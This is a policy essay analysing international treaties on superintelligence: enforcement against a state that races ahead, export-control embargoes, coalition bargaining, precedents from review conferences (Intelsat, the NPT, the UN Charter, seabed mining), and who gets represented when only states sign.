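The second row, on suspending obligations, could matter most in a race. After a breach of a halt treaty, each of the four remaining parties could suspend its own obligations, but after a lawful withdrawal they would still be bound to one another. If they waited to see how the leading state behaved after it left before giving notice themselves, and the treaty required four months' notice, they would remain bound for four more months while it raced.

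A departure that ignores the treaty's conditions is a repudiation, which Article 60 of the Vienna Convention treats as a material breach. A leading state therefore has a legal reason to meet those conditions, and the others have a reason to check that it did. Under MIRI's halt treaty, a state that left without giving up its chips would breach its duty to do so, and the remaining parties could take countermeasures until it complied. Every former member also stays bound by general international law, including the UN Charter's ban on using or threatening force.

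### MIRI's protective actions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes well beyond these general rules. A party with a concern about another can demand an explanation, which the other party must give within five days. The Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours.

Article XII allows "protective actions" against members, non-members and former members. A party may take them if there is "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or imminently intends, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, destroy hardware by military force.

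The acting state must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or seek regime change, and it must minimise harm to civilians where practical. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

Any single party may act without the Council's permission, so an accused member of the Council cannot veto the response. But the evidence test is easy to meet, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its low limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft also requires actions to be necessary and proportionate. This should rule out bombing a data centre over one such run, but the state planning the attack is the first to judge whether it meets the requirement. The Council reviews that judgment afterwards by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was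 excessive, while a smaller state could not.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, and that explicit terms make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. They cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In each case strong states attacked a much weaker one, so these examples are poor evidence that four lesser powers could do the same to the strongest state in the world.

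### Self-defence before an attack

The draft justifies force under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, even when it breaches a treaty.

Many governments accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over a steamboat that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be so immediate and overwhelming that there is no time for deliberation. A training run that might produce a dangerous system next year falls well short of that standard. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, which Israel defended as preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the bombing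 unanimously.

Scher and colleagues answer that the scale and speed of the danger may require states to act early. States might be unable to stop a superintelligence that was about to attack, so their last chance to defend themselves would come while it was still in training. American and British officials have similarly argued that a terrorist attack counts as imminent if the present is the last good opportunity to prevent it.

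This argument convincingly explains why a frightened government would act, but it is weaker as a legal justification. Officials who claim to be using their last opportunity to prevent an attack must still identify someone who intends to attack. The leading state may have no such intention, and if the fear is that it will lose control of its system, nobody is planning an attack. The same reasoning would also allow any state to bomb a rival whose growth it feared.

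The treaty itself could provide a legal basis for using force, since a state can consent to foreign military action on its territory. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years in advance still binds a state that later objects. Drafters could make a member's consent survive its withdrawal, but states that never joined would have given none. However, Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of. Most lawyers think the core of the ban on force is such a norm.

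The legal doubts matter less to a government that believes its survival is at stake than to the allies whose airfields and intelligence it needs. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that such doubts would not save a rogue project. It argues that if the leaders of several major powers sincerely believed their lives depended on nobody building superintelligence, and said so clearly, they could change the incentives of a ruler who disagreed. This is plausible for a ruler surrounded by stronger states.

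### What the remaining parties could withhold

Most of the remaining parties' leverage is economic. If the United States were the leading state, it would still need Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories and memory from South Korea, where two of the three main suppliers are based. If China led, it would face the United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply chain. But China has been under export controls for years and is building its own chip industry, so a further embargo might hurt it less than a sudden one would hurt the United States.

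MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state outside the coalition would gradually lose its stock. The loss would take years. If a fifth of a state's computing power became useless each year, a complete embargo would still leave it with about 89% after six months. If it had planned to double its computing power every year, it would at that point have about 63% of what it had expected.

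A government could act much faster against data centres on its own soil, by ordering them to stop serving the leading state's companies. It could also ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty, as MIRI suggests. This would reduce the revenue that pays for new data centres.

Skilled people are another source of leverage. Scher and colleagues cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a leading model. The remaining parties could fund other work for their own researchers and threaten to prosecute any who joined a forbidden project. These steps would become less effective as AI took over the research. The parties could back up any of their measures with military force, though its value against a nuclear-armed state would be limited.

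### How an embargo works and leaks

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States introduced a rule that shows both the reach of an embargo and its gaps. Washington had long restricted sales of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them remotely in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, describes the rule's aim in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as preventing companies from getting around the controls in this way.

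The rule reaches foreign data centres through the hardware they buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences because of the risk of diversion, except for qualifying American-owned buyers.

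But the gap the rule is meant to close had been open for years. Since November 2023 the bureau had required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a separate, broader rule on chip exports. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese companies then acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that the 2023 requirement still applied (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The bureau took almost six more months to deal with rented computing.

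Washington also loosened the embargo deliberately. In January 2026 the bureau stopped refusing by default to license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to review them case by case, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A coalition would have more trouble staying consistent, because each member would face pressure from its own exporters. If the leading state were seven months ahead, the coalition would not have three years to find the gaps, so the treaty should cover subsidiaries and rented computing from the start.

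The same kind of rule could also work against the remaining parties. Many of their data centres depend on American chips, and if the United States were in the lead, it could respond to an embargo by refusing to supply more.

### One breach at three stages

In the five-state case, if the leading state withheld its system from the board while only slightly ahead, nearly every response by the other four would work to some extent, because the leading state would still need them for its next generation of systems. They could demand an explanation, take the dispute to a fast tribunal, close their markets and stop supplying chip-making equipment.

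The risks at this stage are mostly economic. Companies would lose sales, and the leading state might retaliate and would have a strong reason to build its own supply chain. A wrong accusation could break up a treaty that everyone was obeying. The four are more likely to do too little than too much, because the breach would look small compared with the harm from punishing it.

Now suppose they let it pass, and the leading state is six months from decisive capability. Its AI does most of its research, which Delaney thinks could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. A chip embargo and most courts would act too slowly. The four could still recall their staff and cut off the leading state's access to computing power in their countries. If that were 40% of its total, and progress depended only on computing power, the remaining six months of work would take ten. The extra four months could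 be enough to negotiate, or to get a shutdown switch installed.

They might also consider sabotage or air strikes, which have the difficulties described earlier. The danger is greatest at this point, because both sides know that time is short. The leading state could take the loss of its foreign data centres as the start of a war, or skip safety tests to finish sooner. The four would be acting on uncertain evidence, and a mistake could needlessly kill a great many people.

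If the leading state reaches decisive capability, its breach of the treaty is still unlawful, but the four remaining parties have few ways to pressure it. It could live without their markets, replace their researchers with AI and eventually make its own equipment. Delaney expects a state far enough ahead could also interfere with its rivals' AI development, so they could not count on catching up. If Fearon is right, any nuclear weapons they had might still deter an invasion, but would not get them a seat on the board.

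The remaining parties could still use what they already had, such as working copies of earlier models or pieces of a key that the leading state still needed. They could also appeal to that state's voters and officials. Open resistance would invite retaliation they could not answer. They would probably do best to give up on shared control and bargain for their independence and a modest share of the wealth.

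### Separate deals with the leading state

The four may not act together even while they could succeed, because the leading state can offer one of them a separate deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty is worth 10 to each of them and an embargo costs each of them 2. If all four hold firm, the leading state gives in and each ends up with 8. If any of them drops out, the embargo fails and those who held firm lose 2. The leading state offers each government 6 to drop out.

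All four governments would be better off if they all held firm. But if each government thinks that each of the others has an 80% chance of holding firm, independently of the rest, it sees only a 51% chance that all three will. Holding firm is then worth 3.1 on average, which is less than the deal is worth, so the government takes the deal. It would refuse only if it thought each of the others had at least about a 93% chance of holding firm.

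The coalition would be more likely to hold if any three of the four governments could make the embargo work. At the same 80%, holding firm would be worth about 7.0, assuming that a government that took the deal lost its share under the treaty. But chip-making is badly suited to such an arrangement because only one company, which is Dutch, makes the most advanced lithography machines, so the leading state might need to win over only the Dutch government.

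The law discourages such deals but does not prevent them. Articles 41 and 58 of the Vienna Convention let some parties change or suspend a treaty among themselves only if this does not harm the others' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. A party that secretly gave up the common board in return for cheap access to the system would therefore breach the treaty. If the leading state had lawfully withdrawn, it could sign a new treaty with that party, but the party would still be responsible to the other three for breaking the old one. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening unlawful force, but a government that signed out of fear might also be too afraid to report the threat.

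A single government that had been bought off could also stop the four from ending the treaty together, because Article 60 requires them to be unanimous. Drafters can replace that rule with a majority vote that excludes the accused. They could also make the embargo start automatically when inspectors report that a state has shut them out, so that no government has to act first. A common fund could compensate the countries whose companies lost the most business, probably the Netherlands and South Korea. The parties would have to pay into it in advance, since after a breach each would prefer that the others pay.

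## Whether promised review conferences happen and what they change

If the remaining parties could not make a much stronger state obey a treaty, they might still hope to get fairer terms from that state later. Forethought's interim treaty for a joint AI project and Finke's five-year limit on training computation both depend on a review conference. This is a meeting that a treaty requires its parties to hold to examine, extend or change it. Finke thinks a fixed term that ends with a conference vote has good precedent. Governments have promised such conferences on satellites, nuclear weapons, the UN Charter and seabed mining, with very different results.

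### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, members voted in proportion to their shares of the investment. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962, and it started with 61%. Each member's share shrank as more countries joined, but the agreement limited the newcomers' combined quotas to 17%. Comsat could therefore never fall below 83% of its original share, or about 50.6%.

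Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone, although a meeting was valid only if other members with at least 8.5% of the votes attended. For major decisions, such as the type of satellite or the price of using it, the agreement in the UK Treaty Series required Comsat to win support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. The other members could pass nothing without Comsat, which also managed the system day to day.

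The United States called the promised Intelsat conference on time, in early 1969. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the talks, recalled that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, had expected to finish in a single meeting (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). The talks instead took 27 months. Intelsat had grown from 11 members to 69, and most of them wanted an international organisation instead of one that the United States dominated. Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

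| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Votes needed to block a major decision | Comsat alone | Comsat and three other governors |
| Daily management | Comsat | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Separate regional systems | Members planned a single global system | Allowed after consultation |

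In the second row, a major decision by the new Board of Governors needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their votes. With 40% of the votes, Comsat could stop the others from reaching two-thirds. To prevent them from using the second option, it needed three other governors to side with it.

### Why Washington accepted less

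The interim terms would have continued if the talks had failed, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing every proposal. But any member could leave with three months' notice. An international satellite call needs an earth station at both ends, so the network would have been worth little to Comsat if other countries had left.

Another reason, according to Washburn, was that Comsat's managers expected American use of the system to grow more slowly than everyone else's. Since ownership was related to use, the company's share was going to fall anyway. President Kennedy had also wanted from the start to share the technology with the world. But Washburn had the impression that James McCormack, Comsat's chairman at the time, took the outcome as a personal defeat.

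The United States also kept some power that did not depend on votes. European countries wanted their own satellites but needed American rockets to launch them. Under the new terms, they first had to ask Intelsat's Assembly, in which each state had one vote, whether a separate system would harm Intelsat. A letter published by the US State Department records a disagreement about what counted as a negative finding. On one reading, two-thirds of the Assembly had to vote against the system. American negotiators thought it was enough for the system to fall short of two-thirds in favour. The answer affected what Washington would do for the Europeans if the Assembly turned them down.

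The Assembly's findings were only recommendations, which later suited the United States. By 1985 American regulators had approved private systems that would compete with Intelsat, which by then had 110 members. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat found that the systems would do it significant economic harm.

Intelsat is the most encouraging precedent for an interim AI treaty, because the strongest member gave up its majority at a conference it had promised to hold. However, it did so when it needed its partners and expected its share to shrink.

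### What non-nuclear states obtained in 1995

The NPT allows five states to have nuclear weapons, in return for a commitment to pursue disarmament, and forbids them to all other parties. Because some governments were unwilling to accept this permanently in 1968, Article X required a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not specify what would happen if they reached no decision.

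The conference opened in April 1995. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, many non-nuclear states had reservations about making the treaty permanent because they saw regular reviews and periodic decisions on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. Indonesia and its allies proposed 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority objected. Canada proposed indefinite extension. Canada's proposal had 111 sponsors and Indonesia's had 14, according to the official record (United Nations, 1995). With 178 parties, 90 votes were enough, so Canada's side could have won without concessions.

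When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it in 1995, they also agreed to further measures, because most of them thought such an important decision should have general support. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes the result as a package of three decisions and a resolution. Besides making the treaty permanent, the parties agreed to hold a review conference every five years, with three preparatory meetings before each. They also set out principles for judging progress, including a ban on nuclear tests by September 1996, negotiations to stop the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. The resolution, which Arab states had required in return for their agreement, supported a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

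Rauf and Johnson report in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension* that 174 of the 178 parties approved the package without a vote. A Canadian diplomat called the aim "permanence with accountability".

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's permanent extension has held up better than the accountability that was supposed to come with it. States finished the test-ban treaty in September 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the United States and China are among those that have not ratified it. There is still no treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, and no zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The two largest arsenals shrank considerably, mainly under agreements between Washington and Moscow.

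Non-nuclear states had given up their chance to make the nuclear powers ask for another extension. Under Indonesia's plan, the next decision would have come in 2020, when a majority could have demanded proof of progress before extending the treaty again. It is doubtful how much they could have gained this way, because letting the NPT lapse would also have freed their neighbours to build bombs, and the nuclear powers would have known they did not want that.

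### The 2026 NPT conference

The review conferences in 2000 and 2010 agreed on further lists of disarmament steps, but the three most recent, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, produced no agreed outcome. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three in a row had never failed before. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

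In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. After four weeks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward for adoption.

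Agreement at the 2026 NPT review conference would have changed little. The president had weakened the text through four drafts in search of consensus, and Kimball, in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the last one "very modest". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut, including a call for a successor to New START and a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The final draft also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely, though non-nuclear states had worried in 1995 that it would.

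Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the review conference's failure on the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Those powers had little to fear from that failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that everyone was still legally bound by the treaty, and the parties will meet again in 2031. The American representative suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance.

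### The UN Charter conference that never met

The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* describes the founders' promise of a Charter review as a concession to countries that disliked the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the General Assembly and any seven of the Council's then eleven members could call a general conference. If no conference had been held by the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, a proposal to call one would go on the agenda automatically, and the Assembly vote required would drop to a simple majority. No permanent member could veto the call, but all five would have to ratify any amendment the conference proposed.

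The item duly appeared on the agenda in 1955. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* recommended supporting a conference in principle while leaving the date open. Officials did not want a conference in 1956, an American election year, and expected one held during high tension to do more harm than good. Britain and France were reluctant to decide yet, the Soviet bloc opposed the idea, and many other governments doubted that the permanent members would ratify anything important.

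The UN General Assembly decided that the conference would take place "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to choose the date. Sharei (2026), in *Reviving Article 109*, recounts that the Assembly renewed the committee's mandate six times between 1957 and 1965, but the committee did not set a date. The Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records that the committee met for only two days that September. The Assembly then kept the committee but stopped giving it deadlines, and the conference has never met.

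Sharei, who wants states to revive Article 109, argues that the permanent members would not necessarily block reform. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. China was the only permanent member to vote in favour, but all five had ratified the change within 20 months. This shows that pressure from a growing membership can make strong states change position. But they accepted only extra seats for others and kept their vetoes, so the example is weaker evidence that a conference could persuade a state to give up control of superintelligence.

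### A seabed conference that depended on mining

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an international authority to regulate mining. Developing countries hoped for a share of the profits, but industrialised countries had most of the technology. Article 155 required a review conference 15 years after commercial production began. If the conference had not agreed on a mining system after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them.

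This was a much stronger promise than Article 109, because the majority could change the rules for a powerful state against its will. The Reagan administration gave that as one of its reasons for rejecting the Convention. Several other industrialised countries also stayed out. By 1993 almost all the states that had ratified were developing ones, so the mining system lacked most of the countries that could pay for it or do the mining.

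In 1994 the parties and the industrialised countries negotiated a new agreement that set aside the main provisions of Article 155. The authority's Assembly can still review the system at any time on its Council's recommendation, but amendments must go through the ordinary procedure, in which a single Council member can block them. The agreement also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Council if it joined. The United States obtained many of the changes it had demanded and signed the agreement, but it did not join because the Senate never gave its approval.

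Even without the 1994 agreement, the conference would not have met. Commercial production had still not begun 30 years later, so the 15-year period would not have started.

### Dates, defaults and voting rules

| Conference | What set the date | If the parties failed to agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | A deadline in the treaty | Interim terms continued | The United States lost its majority |
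| NPT, 1995 | 25 years after entry into force | Unclear | The treaty became permanent, in return for promises |
| NPT, 2026 | The five-year cycle agreed in 1995 | The treaty continued unchanged | No agreed outcome |
| UN Charter | A later vote | The Charter continued unchanged | The conference never met |
| Seabed mining | The start of commercial production | Three-quarters could impose changes | A new agreement removed the conference |

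In these five cases, the parties met when the treaty or an earlier decision had set the date, but not when they still had to choose a date or wait for an event. A treaty on superintelligence should therefore fix the date of the conference and name the government that must convene it, as Intelsat's did. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but including these terms would take negotiators very little effort.

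Fixing a date for a review did not ensure that the strongest states gave anything up. For the UN Charter and the 2026 NPT conference, this was partly because the permanent members of the Security Council and the nuclear powers keep their privileges if nothing changes. The United States, Intelsat's strongest member, also stood to benefit if nothing changed, but it made concessions because it needed its partners to stay.

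Suppose a joint system is worth 100 while everyone takes part. The strongest member receives 60, and the others threaten to leave unless it accepts 40. If their departure would destroy 90% of the value, the strongest member would be left with 10, so it should accept 40. If their departure would destroy 20%, it would keep 80, so it should let them go. The threat works only if their departure would destroy more than 60% of the value and the strongest member believes they would leave.

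Giving every state an equal vote does not always help weak states. The 1995 conference decided by majority, and most states supported the outcome the nuclear powers wanted. A consensus rule protects weak states from having terms imposed on them, but it also protects the strongest state. The seabed rule avoided both problems in principle, but the strongest state refused to join the treaty.

### A conference held after one party has superintelligence

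Intelsat's main lesson may not apply to a joint AI project, because the leading state's need for its partners could fall very quickly. Before the leading state has superintelligence, losing its partners' chips, staff and data centres might destroy most of the project's value. Afterwards, its AI might design substitutes for all of them. The project in the example above would then move from the 90% case towards the 20% case, and the other members' threat to leave would stop working.

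Comsat also expected its share of satellite traffic to fall, so it lost little by agreeing to a cap on its votes. A state that controlled superintelligence would probably expect its share of the world economy to rise. It would get better terms each year that it delayed the review conference, and it could delay without openly refusing, as the UN's members did, by proposing a committee to find an appropriate time.

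Forethought's draft avoids one of the seabed treaty's mistakes by setting a final deadline of 2045, whether or not AGI has arrived. But the conference could come several years after AGI, when the leading state might no longer need the other members. MacAskill's one-month convention would come sooner, but only if his panel recognised the threshold in time. A treaty could instead require a conference every year or two from signature. Most would probably achieve little, like the recent NPT reviews, but at least one would likely take place while the other members still had something to offer.

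The drafters could also change the default so that the strongest member loses something if the parties fail to agree. For example, the American share of the votes in a joint project could fall by four percentage points a year until the parties agreed on permanent terms. Starting from 52%, the United States would lose its majority after one year and reach Intelsat's cap of 40% after three. This would give Washington a reason to negotiate early, but it might also refuse to sign, as it did over seabed mining. And if the United States already had a decisive advantage, it could ignore the voting shares whether or not they had changed.

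A majority vote might not protect the other members either. The leading state could offer new medicines or cheap access to its AI to governments that supported its proposals, and it might well assemble a larger majority than Canada did in 1995. The others could reduce this risk by requiring the agreement of a fixed number of founders, as in Forethought's summary for major decisions, but the leading state might win over those founders too if it had enough to offer.

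In 1995 non-nuclear states agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, a decision they could not reverse, and much of what they received in return was promises about future negotiations. Members of an AI project may face a similar choice if the leading state asks them to make its interim terms permanent. They would do better to demand things the leading state can deliver before the vote, such as working copies of the current model or data centres on their own soil.

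## Who is represented when only states sign

At the 1995 NPT conference, each government had one vote, whether it ruled a billion people or ten thousand, and whether or not those people had elected it. A treaty on superintelligence would probably also have only governments as parties, although it would affect everyone alive and many people not yet born.

Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can conclude a treaty without showing any special authority, and the other parties need not ask whether the public agrees. The practical reason for leaving treaties to governments is that they usually control the police, courts and borders. This lets them close a laboratory or stop a shipment of chips, which even a popular opposition party cannot do.

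### Whom governments leave out

China's government would sign for about 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out. Peoples without a state depend on governments that may be hostile to them to represent them. The roughly 30 million Kurds, for example, live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria.

Taiwan has an elected government and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but few states recognise it. It still joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, a few weeks after China, as a "separate customs territory". An AI treaty could similarly admit any territory that controls its own chip exports.

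Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that even in a global democracy, most beings with moral status would have no vote, because most of them do not exist yet. Others are animals, or digital minds if any AI systems turn out to have interests. Giving each digital mind a vote would not be safe, since a developer might copy one a million times before an election. A trustee could speak for all these groups. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. A treaty could give a trustee more power, such as a veto over irreversible decisions, but governments would still choose the trustee.

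### Three ways to count votes

The table compares three rules for a treaty with worldwide membership. The last column uses approximate voting shares in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes depend mostly on members' financial contributions.

| Country | One country, one vote | By population | By contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 2.6% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 6.1% |
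| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 16.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 0.5% | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

If each country had one vote, a citizen of Saint Kitts and Nevis would have roughly 7,000 times the voting power of an American. Forethought objects that around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number of such countries is closer to 60 among UN members, but the objection is still a good one.

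Votes by population would treat people more equally, as long as their governments represented them. But the United States would have only 4% of the votes and would almost certainly refuse to join. Votes by contribution would suit the United States better but would favour rich countries. In the IMF, for example, Nigeria has less than a third as many votes as the Netherlands, despite having about 13 times as many people.

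Forethought prefers fixed, weighted votes, which would stop countries from gaining power by adding citizens, but it admits that the weights could eventually become very disproportionate. If negotiators had fixed votes by population in 1950, Europe would still have more than twice as many votes as Africa, even though Africa now has about twice as many people. The treaty could reduce this problem by adjusting the weights every ten years, with a limit on how much any country could gain.

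### Forethought's case for a coalition of democracies

Forethought argues that if the first AGI project might become a world government, a coalition of democracies should run it. The strongest argument for this is practical. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for one could lead Washington to build AGI alone, which might end in autocracy.

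Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. However, people who would welcome a strong leader of their own might still oppose a foreign one.

Forethought argues that going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented matters much more for moral diversity, meaning the range of values that influence the future, than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. The first step is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the second adds only about one more.

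The arithmetic is right, since the nine founding countries in "Intelsat for AGI" have about 770 million people and the world has nearly eleven times as many. But measuring representation in orders of magnitude gives strange results. Replacing a dictator with a committee of 100 generals would be a gain of two orders of magnitude, about twice the gain from adding the 7.4 billion people outside the nine countries.

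The coalition's nine founders are all rich countries, so values that are common in India or Nigeria but rare in those nine would have little influence, however many Americans and Germans took part. The argument would be more convincing if the coalition were a random sample of humanity, since a hundred million people chosen at random would hold nearly every view that exists.

People also want representation because it protects them, and everyone left out lacks that protection. The nine countries contain about 9% of the world's population, and about 95% of children are born outside them. Democracies have not always treated outsiders well. For example, Britain had an elected parliament throughout the nineteenth century while it ruled India without Indians' consent.

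Forethought is right that avoiding a single ruler matters most, because a single ruler could harm everyone. Whether its coalition would prevent this depends on who controls the votes. With 52% of the equity, the United States would have 78% of the founders' combined votes. If one president directed all those votes, the number of people with real influence could be much closer to one than to a hundred million.

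### The case for admitting every country

Superintelligence could give a few governments lasting power over people who never agreed to it. Supporters of universal membership can argue that everyone subject to that power should have a say in how governments use it, and that sharing the profits with them does not replace that say.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that non-members could rely on the benefits and promise of sovereignty that Forethought would offer them. In global health, poorer countries that supply genetic material for research usually do not receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products, despite several international agreements. The United States might also share AI in ways that reinforce its own dominance. A member with a vote could at least object before the others changed the terms.

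Excluding countries is also dangerous. Forethought accepts that outsiders might steal model weights, neglect safety or attack the project if they feared a world government. Under a halt treaty, any outsider with enough chips could host the forbidden work.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but makes it hard for countries to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. If each government had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, nine governments would all accept it 91% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only 14% of the time.

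A treaty could have different memberships for different duties. Every country could join the ban on development outside the project and receive the promise of sovereignty, while a smaller group ran the project. The wider membership could have a veto over changes to that promise.

### Seats for workers, employers and parliamentarians

The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives votes to people outside government. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, each member country sends four delegates to the annual conference. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. Governments therefore hold half the votes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Labor Organization (ILO)* notes.

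The conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a labour convention. Governments cannot reach that alone, but they can if all the workers' delegates or all the employers' delegates join them. The convention then binds only the states that ratify it, so governments still make the final decision.

The ILO's tripartite system works badly where unions and companies are not independent of the government. When the United States announced in 1975 that it would leave the ILO, its first complaint was "the Erosion of Tripartite Representation", according to *The United States and the ILO*. The Heritage Foundation's *International Labor Organization* quotes the American letter, which described a growing bloc of workers' and employers' delegates "wholly under the domination of government". An AI treaty that gave seats to companies or researchers would have the same problem in any country whose government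 could choose those delegates.

A UN parliamentary assembly would seat politicians instead. A campaign founded in 2007 wants the General Assembly to create one as an advisory body, which would not require amending the UN Charter. The assembly could start with members of national parliaments and later hold direct elections, as the European Parliament did in 1979. Democracies would have opposition parties seated alongside governing ones, though one-party states would presumably send loyal members.

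The European Parliament's seat allocation is also a compromise between counting countries and counting people. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has six, so a Maltese citizen has about nine times the representation of a German. If each country had one vote, the ratio would be about 150.

### Citizens chosen by lottery

The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lottery rather than election, give them time with experts and ask them for recommendations. The first global assembly, held in 2021, discussed the climate. Its organisers used NASA population data to choose 100 places, favouring densely populated areas (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Local groups knocked on doors and approached people in the street to find candidates. The organisers then chose 100 of these candidates, whose mix of ages, genders, education and views on climate change reflected the world's. The members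 met online for 68 hours over twelve weeks.

Governments largely ignored the Global Assembly's recommendations. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the UN climate conference nor any government formally endorsed them. The organisers feared that powerful institutions would take over the process, so they had not sought the UN climate body's formal endorsement. They also presented the recommendations on the conference's first day, after much of the negotiating had already happened. The share of assembly members who expected it to make a considerable difference fell from about 70% to just over half.

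A second assembly, on food and climate, had a closer link to a government. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, it was part of work supporting Brazil's presidency of the COP30 climate conference. The organisers paid the members, and local hosts helped with translation. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories deliberated for 42 hours between January and March 2026.

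Each of the 22 recommendations won at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), by Rich Wilson, one of the organisers. The assembly wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice. Support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points during the discussions. It is hard to tell whether the members were responding to good evidence or to the way the organisers and experts framed the subject, because there was no second group that heard different experts.

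An assembly this small will miss many groups. If its 105 members were drawn purely at random, a group of 30 million people, such as the Kurds, would have about a two-in-three chance of being left out. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then they have to decide which groups deserve them.

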